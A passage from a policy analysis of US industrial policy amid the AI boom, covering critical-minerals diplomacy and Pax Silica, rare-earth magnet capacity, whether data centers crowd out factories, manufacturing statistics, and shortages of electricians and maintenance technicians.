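AsiaOne's *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces sceptical G7, divided industry* (2026) reports that by June other G7 governments were questioning who would pay the plan's higher prices and how far down the supply chain support should extend. They were also wary of basing prices on a Pentagon AI model. France wanted a permanent secretariat, while the US preferred quick agreements with one country at a time.

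Some of those agreements contain little. For example, a US declaration with Chile in March 2026 set up consultations on critical minerals, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

### What Pax Silica has delivered

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 for a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

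*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, from Australia's Department of Industry (2025), commits members to very little. They express support for joint projects, trusted suppliers and closer cooperation on investment security, and agree to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. The declaration sets no production targets, purchase commitments, deadlines or penalties for inaction. The US agreement with Taiwan is much firmer because it ties tariff relief to new factories.

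Later announcements have been more specific. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the initiative, described a planned "Pax Pass" for partners that ship valuable AI supply-chain goods (The National, 2026). In November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose two reported aims do not add production capacity. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes it as an agreement to treat protecting these supply chains as a shared task, and *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) emphasizes its aim of preventing the theft or misuse of technology.

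Funding is still small and uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, with open questions about who will finance them. The IEA estimates that rare-earth supply chains alone need about $60 billion of investment outside China over the next decade, of which the proposed fund would cover about 0.4%.

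### Should the magnets come from allies or from home?

Geology makes complete self-sufficiency unrealistic. The United States has a large mine for light rare earths but no comparable source of dysprosium, and the IEA thinks no country can build a secure supply chain from mine to magnet alone. Allies have already helped, since China's share of refining fell partly because Malaysia's output rose. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) cautions that refining capacity outside China is still relatively small. Allies can also reduce how much material they need. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan worked with its manufacturers to cut rare-earth demand by 30%.

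But China can put pressure on an ally as easily as on the United States. It tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses in January 2026, and its suspended October rules would cover allied factories too. During an industrial explosion, an allied government would also have its own robot makers to supply. A magnet plant in Texas avoids that conflict, though it may need Chinese equipment and foreign dysprosium.

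The most practical approach is for the United States to rely on allies for much of the ore and separation, hold reserves of heavy rare earths, and make metal and magnets at home. Making metal and magnets doesn't require a particular deposit, and the shortage is worst at those steps. By 2035, planned magnet production outside China would use only a third of the rare earths that mines outside China expect to produce. More mining would not fix this shortage, yet in August 2026 the administration promoted over $2 billion of mining deals in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Billions in New Deals and Investments* (2026).

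Building magnet plants quickly enough will be hard. MP's 10X factory should take about three years from announcement to opening. Going from 12,000 tons of magnets in 2028 to the 90,000 tons needed for current uses and 15 million humanoids would take almost three doublings, or nearly nine years if each took as long as 10X. Companies could go faster by building many copies of one plant at once, but only if someone outside China first expanded production of the presses and furnaces the plants need.

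## Whether the AI building boom helps or crowds out factories

A new magnet plant and a data center both need electricians, finance, power and heavy equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of combined capital spending in 2026, according to company figures Fortune published in October 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. These totals include projects abroad and some unrelated to AI, but data centers account for most of the growth. The spending could crowd out factories by bidding away the resources they need, or it could pay for new factories by increasing purchases of manufactured goods.

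### Factory jobs, output and construction

Manufacturers employed 12.7 million people in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures in Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). That was 104,000, or 0.8%, more than a year earlier. 每日经济新闻's *美国11月制造业就业人数增加1.3万人 半导体行业增加3000人* (2026) reports that factory employment has grown by 117,000 since its low in December 2025. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November, including 3,000 at makers of chips and other electronic components. Makers of durable goods added 14,000, according to Smith's *November Jobs Report* (2026), so makers of nondurable goods such as food and chemicals lost about 1,000.

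Factories shed workers during 2025 and started hiring again in 2026, so each side in the political argument can cite a job count that supports it. The White House counted 72,000 factory jobs added in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *White House Says U.S. Manufacturing Added 72,000 Jobs in 2026* (2026). The president's Council of Economic Advisers credited tariffs and reshoring, according to D'Abrosca's *Key American industry seeing blue-collar jobs boom* (2026). In *Trump Administration Promised a Manufacturing Revival in 2026* (2026), the American Economic Liberties Project counted a loss of 75,000 industrial jobs between Trump's return to office and mid-2026.

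The recovery may also be weaker than the BLS figures suggest. Chinn (2026) notes in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* that a separate series from the payroll company ADP was essentially flat over the previous eight months. Even in the BLS data, the number of production workers has barely recovered, so managers, engineers and office staff apparently account for much of the growth.

The best monthly series for output is the index in the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). The table uses the Federal Reserve's October release, which gives separate figures for chips and computers. Each industry's contribution is its share of manufacturing multiplied by its growth.

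| Industry | Share of manufacturing | Growth, year to September 2026 | Contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other electronic components | 2.0% | 19.9% | 0.39 |
| Communications equipment | 0.6% | 15.2% | 0.09 |
| Computers and peripherals | 0.3% | 6.5% | 0.02 |
| Machinery | 7.2% | 6.9% | 0.50 |
| Electrical equipment and appliances | 3.0% | 5.4% | 0.16 |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 7.6% | −0.8% | −0.06 |
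| Nondurable goods | 46.6% | −1.1% | −0.51 |
| All manufacturing | 100% | 1.1% | 1.1 |

Chips accounted for about a third of the growth, although they make up only 2% of manufacturing. Computers, a category that includes servers, accounted for almost none. The American computer industry is about a fifth the size of the furniture industry by the Federal Reserve's weights.

A single annual growth rate can mislead, however. One month later, growth for all manufacturing had doubled to 2.2%, mostly because the annual change in car production swung from −0.8% to 9.5%. The Federal Reserve's annual revision then cut the growth in factory output since January 2025 from 4% to 2.6%, according to *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant* (Chinn, 2026). At the revised pace, output would take almost 50 years to double.

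*Reshoring’s Bottleneck*, by Tutino, puts manufacturing at roughly 10% of GDP. That share can fall while factories produce more, if services grow faster.

Spending on factory construction has moved in the opposite direction from jobs and output. It roughly tripled between 2021 and mid-2024 as companies started building chip and battery plants. *America's Manufacturing Recovery Is Uneven as Factory Construction Falls* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that private spending had fallen nearly 18% by late 2026. Wolf Street still describes factory construction as booming, which is fair compared with the years before 2022. The White House's count of nearly 112,000 more factory construction jobs since Trump took office is harder to reconcile with lower spending.

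### What the series can say about policy

Several policies and a huge private building boom happened at the same time, so crediting a tariff or subsidy for changes in these statistics would require knowing what factories would have done without it.

Recent industry and trade data fit an expansion led by AI demand better than one led by tariff protection, though tariffs may take longer to work. Growth was fastest in chips and communications equipment, where demand from AI companies is strong and tariffs hardly apply to the main products. Primary metals, which 50% tariffs protect, grew 1.3% in the year to September and 4.8% in the year to October. The American Economic Liberties Project found that the manufactured-goods trade deficit was 5% wider in the first half of 2026 than in the same period before Trump's return. Domestic goods had therefore not replaced imports overall.

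Factory construction spending can fall whether projects are going well or badly. It drops when a company finishes a fab's shell and starts moving in machines, and also when a company cancels a battery plant.

Jobs are a poor measure of chip policy because a fab produces very valuable output with few workers. The Federal Reserve measures chip output by estimating the value of production and dividing it by a price index, so the 19.9% growth partly reflects better chips and does not mean that fabs processed 19.9% more wafers.

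The Federal Reserve has no monthly product counts for industries that make up about 44% of industrial output, so its monthly index estimates their output from production workers' hours, using past relationships between hours and output. If AI helped workers make more goods per hour, the index would not show most of the gain until fuller annual data arrived.

### How much of the boom reaches the US economy

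In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6%, because shareholders feel richer and spend more. Bivens also describes this effect. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

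About $90 billion is 0.3% of a roughly $30 trillion economy, far less than the $740 billion of capital spending by four companies. The main reason for the gap is imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on imported servers and other equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion, but GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the $6 billion and GDP rises by $4 billion. If the electricians and contractors who earned part of that $4 billion would otherwise have been building a factory, the true gain is even smaller.

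Earlier claims about the boom's effect on growth were often much larger because they did not account for imports. In September 2025 Furman calculated that without investment in data centers and information technology, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). The calculation removed this investment but still deducted the imports it brought in from GDP. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) attributed 80% of the increase in private domestic demand over the same period to data centers and related spending, but noted that most of the high-tech hardware came from abroad.

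For industrial policy, the imports matter more than the GDP figure. Buying servers from Mexico and Taiwan gives the United States the computing capacity that an intelligence explosion would need, but it adds much less to the country's ability to make things.

### What data centers take from factories

*AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao 2026) describes a "two-speed expansion" in the United States, with manufacturing, construction and other industries sensitive to interest rates lagging behind AI. This pattern does not prove that one caused the other. A claim of crowding out requires separate evidence for each resource that factories and data centers both need.

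Heavy borrowing and investment by AI companies can push up interest rates for everyone else. In 2025, Furman guessed that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth as the boom did.

If the AI building boom raised interest rates by half a percentage point (an assumption), the effect on one factory would be moderate. A $100 million plant financed entirely by debt would cost $500,000 more a year in interest, which over 20 years has a present value of about $5 million at an 8% discount rate. By comparison, a 15% duty on $40 million of imported machines would cost the same plant $6 million.

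Spare capacity is another, simpler explanation for the fall in factory construction. American factories ran at 75.9% of their capacity in September 2026, compared with an average of 78.2% since 1972. A manufacturer with idle machines has little reason to build another plant, whatever the interest rate. Bureaucracy Times reports that equipment investment surged while construction fell, but business equipment includes servers, so this is weak evidence that factories were modernizing. The 45% rise in machine tool orders is better evidence, and suggests that a shortage of capital was not stopping manufacturers from buying equipment.

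Construction companies added 93,000 jobs in the year to November 2026, and Wolf Street mentions reports of labor shortages in AI and factory construction, citing electricians as an example. A data center can usually outbid a factory for electricians. If their wages account for a tenth of the construction budget and rise 20%, construction costs rise 2% for both projects. Opening a few days sooner would recover that money for an AI company but not for a gearbox maker.

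There is less evidence about engineers. Employment in the information sector, which includes software publishing, fell by 109,000 over the same year, so some software engineers are probably looking for work, but few of them could design a substation or run a chip-etching process.

**Power.** Factories in PJM's region also pay the higher capacity prices. A factory that draws 20 MW at peak would pay about $210,000 a year at the 2024–25 price and $2.4 million at the 2027–28 price, if its supplier passed on the full amount. Most factories could survive the increase, but it gives companies a reason to build elsewhere, possibly abroad. A plant that cannot get a grid connection loses much more.

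**Equipment.** Waits for transformers and turbines already run to years. How much of a new buyer's supply comes at the expense of others depends on how quickly manufacturers can expand. In a simple market model, the share taken from other buyers is:

crowded-out share = d / (s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which supply rises when the price goes up 1%, and d is the percentage by which other buyers cut their orders. With s = 0.25 and d = 0.5, utilities and factories would otherwise have bought two-thirds of the transformers that data centers buy. If new plants raised s to 2 a few years later, the share would fall to one-fifth. These numbers are illustrative, but crowding out is worst early in a boom because suppliers haven't yet had time to expand. In a takeoff, demand could keep growing faster than suppliers could build, so crowding out might never ease.

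### What data centers buy from factories

The opposing case is that this demand pays for industrial capacity the country would otherwise lack. Wolf Street links the rise in factory employment to strong orders from the AI build-out. Orders rose about 12% over the year, although higher prices account for part of that.

The output data support this for some goods. Output of machinery, which includes turbines and industrial cooling equipment, rose 6.9%, and chip output rose almost 20%. But output of electrical equipment, which includes transformers and switchgear, grew 5.4% in the year to September and only 2.5% in the year to October, even though manufacturers had enough orders to justify far more. The category also includes household appliances, which have been selling poorly, so grid equipment probably grew faster than the total. The clearest failure is in servers. The United States imported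 $143 billion of computer processing units in half a year, while its own computer industry grew 6.5% from a very small base.

New turbine and transformer plants would be useful in an industrial explosion, while plants that make data-center cooling units would be less useful. But AI spending could fall before the new plants have paid for themselves, as gas turbine orders fell in the early 2000s.

The evidence so far suggests that the boom has helped American makers of chips and machinery but done little for most other factories. With so much spare capacity, a general shortage of resources is unlikely to be why manufacturing is weak. The boom crowds out factories in only a few areas, mainly grid connections, large transformers and skilled labor. An AI takeoff would also strain these areas the most.

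### Which skills are scarce

The table combines evidence from the fab and machine tool industries with BLS projections for 2024 to 2034, which put growth across all occupations at about 3%.

| Trade | Evidence of scarcity | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians | reported shortages in AI and factory construction; 9% growth projected | apprenticeship of four or five years |
| Installers of chipmaking equipment | helped delay TSMC's first Arizona fab by about a year | experience with particular machines |
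| Machinists and machine tool builders | limit how fast American tool makers can expand | about four years |
| Industrial mechanics and maintenance workers | 13% growth projected | one or two years, then practice on the job |

National totals are less informative. Burnstein (2026), who heads the robot suppliers' association A3, told a House committee in April that manufacturers had 438,000 vacancies. He also cited a forecast by Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute of up to 1.9 million unfilled jobs by 2033. The vacancies amount to about one factory job in 30, and some jobs are always open because workers change employers. The forecast's upper limit equals 15% of today's factory workforce, and A3 has an interest in citing it because its members sell robots. Companies might also be able to fill some vacancies by offering higher pay.

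But higher pay eases a shortage slowly when few people have the skill. Tutino traces the shortage to decisions made decades ago. Companies moved production abroad and stopped hiring, so many of today's skilled workers have been in the job for decades and will soon retire. Schools also steered students away from trades and toward four-year degrees.

### Training programs and their results

The AI Action Plan recommended more apprenticeships. One good model is FAME, a program for maintenance technicians that combines classes at a local college with paid work in a factory. According to The Manufacturing Institute, it works with nearly 500 companies in 45 locations, and 95% of its graduates have full-time jobs. One study found that graduates earned just under $100,000 a year five years after finishing.

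Some of that success probably comes from selection, because employers choose whom to sponsor and the figures leave out students who drop out. The larger problem is the program's size. If each of the 45 locations graduated 50 technicians a year, FAME would produce 2,250, while BLS projects about 54,000 openings a year for industrial mechanics and related workers.

Copying the program requires instructors, who are experienced technicians that factories want to keep. An electrician who began an apprenticeship when the Action Plan came out in July 2025 will finish in 2029 or 2030. Training therefore has to start years before a takeoff to be useful during one, and unlike a half-built fab, a trained electrician is useful whether or not the takeoff comes.

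### Immigration enforcement at construction sites

Foreign workers are the quickest source of skills the country lacks, and the government has made them harder to employ. On September 4, 2025, immigration agents raided the site of a $4.3 billion battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Georgia. They detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Korean. Many had come to install specialized equipment. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the raid would delay the plant by at least two to three months.

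The government argued that workers had broken the terms of their visas, and supporters of enforcement want companies to train and hire Americans for such jobs. Companies could do that over several years, but the first crew to install a new kind of production line usually has to come from the company that designed it, and US visas suit such crews badly. Later that month, American and South Korean officials confirmed that short-term business visitors may install, service and repair equipment that a company has bought abroad.

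The raid also works against the tariff policy. Washington offers Taiwanese chipmakers tariff relief for building American plants, and those plants will need specialists from Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. If foreign companies worry about arrests, they may send fewer people or delay sending them.

About a quarter of US construction workers are immigrants, so ordinary building work is also vulnerable to immigration enforcement. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 28% of firms said that enforcement had affected them directly or indirectly in the previous six months. The industry still added 93,000 jobs in the year to November 2026. Enforcement may have slowed construction's growth, and the worst delays probably come from losing small groups of specialists.

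### Why automated factories need more technicians

Robots are the usual answer to a labor shortage, but Jesh Ramesh argued in the journal *American Affairs* in September 2026 that automation raises the need for maintenance technicians. Deloitte describes their work as preventive maintenance, troubleshooting and repair.

A simple calculation shows why they matter so much. If a machine runs for an average of F hours between failures and takes R hours to repair, the share of time it is available is:

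A = F / (F + R)

With F = 98 and R = 2, each machine is available 98% of the time. A production line that needs 20 such machines all working at once can run 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the time. If a shortage of technicians stretches each repair to four hours, that falls to about 45%, and the factory loses a third of its output with the same machines. Stocks of half-finished parts between machines would reduce the loss, but they cost money and take up space.

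People on a manual line can often work around a fault, but an automated line stops until someone who understands its motors, sensors and software fixes it. A factory that replaces 100 operators with robots might therefore need only a few extra technicians, yet depend on them completely. Its total demand for labor would fall, but its demand for technicians, the scarcest workers, would rise.

Better sensors could warn technicians before a part fails, which would raise F, and robots might one day do the repairs. Until they can, a policy that subsidizes robots without training technicians could leave small manufacturers with expensive, idle machines.

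### Could AI make less experienced workers good enough?

AI-directed labor, the first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe, could ease the shortage in the jobs that take longest to learn. A new technician could show an AI system a faulty drive and get the kind of advice that now comes from a colleague with 20 years of experience.

The strongest field evidence comes from offices. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. With the suggestions, agents solved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. That last result is encouraging for apprentices, but a wrongly wired transformer does far more damage than a bad reply to a customer, and advice cannot replace hands-on practice.

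Evidence from factories is less encouraging. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that manufacturers who adopted AI tended to lose productivity at first and gain later, as they reorganized their work around it. Their data end in 2021, before today's models, and cover AI in production generally, so they have little bearing on systems that coach individual workers. Even so, a similar delay during a takeoff would leave factories least productive just when demand surged.

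The largest gain might come from using AI to let each electrician supervise more apprentices. If 100 qualified electricians each supervise one apprentice who works at half their speed, together they do the work of 150. If AI guidance let each supervise three apprentices without more mistakes, they would do the work of 250, two-thirds more, with no new qualified electricians. Many states limit the number of apprentices per electrician for safety reasons, so regulators would have to agree. They could test the idea now on a few large sites, with inspectors comparing the error rates of crews with and without AI.
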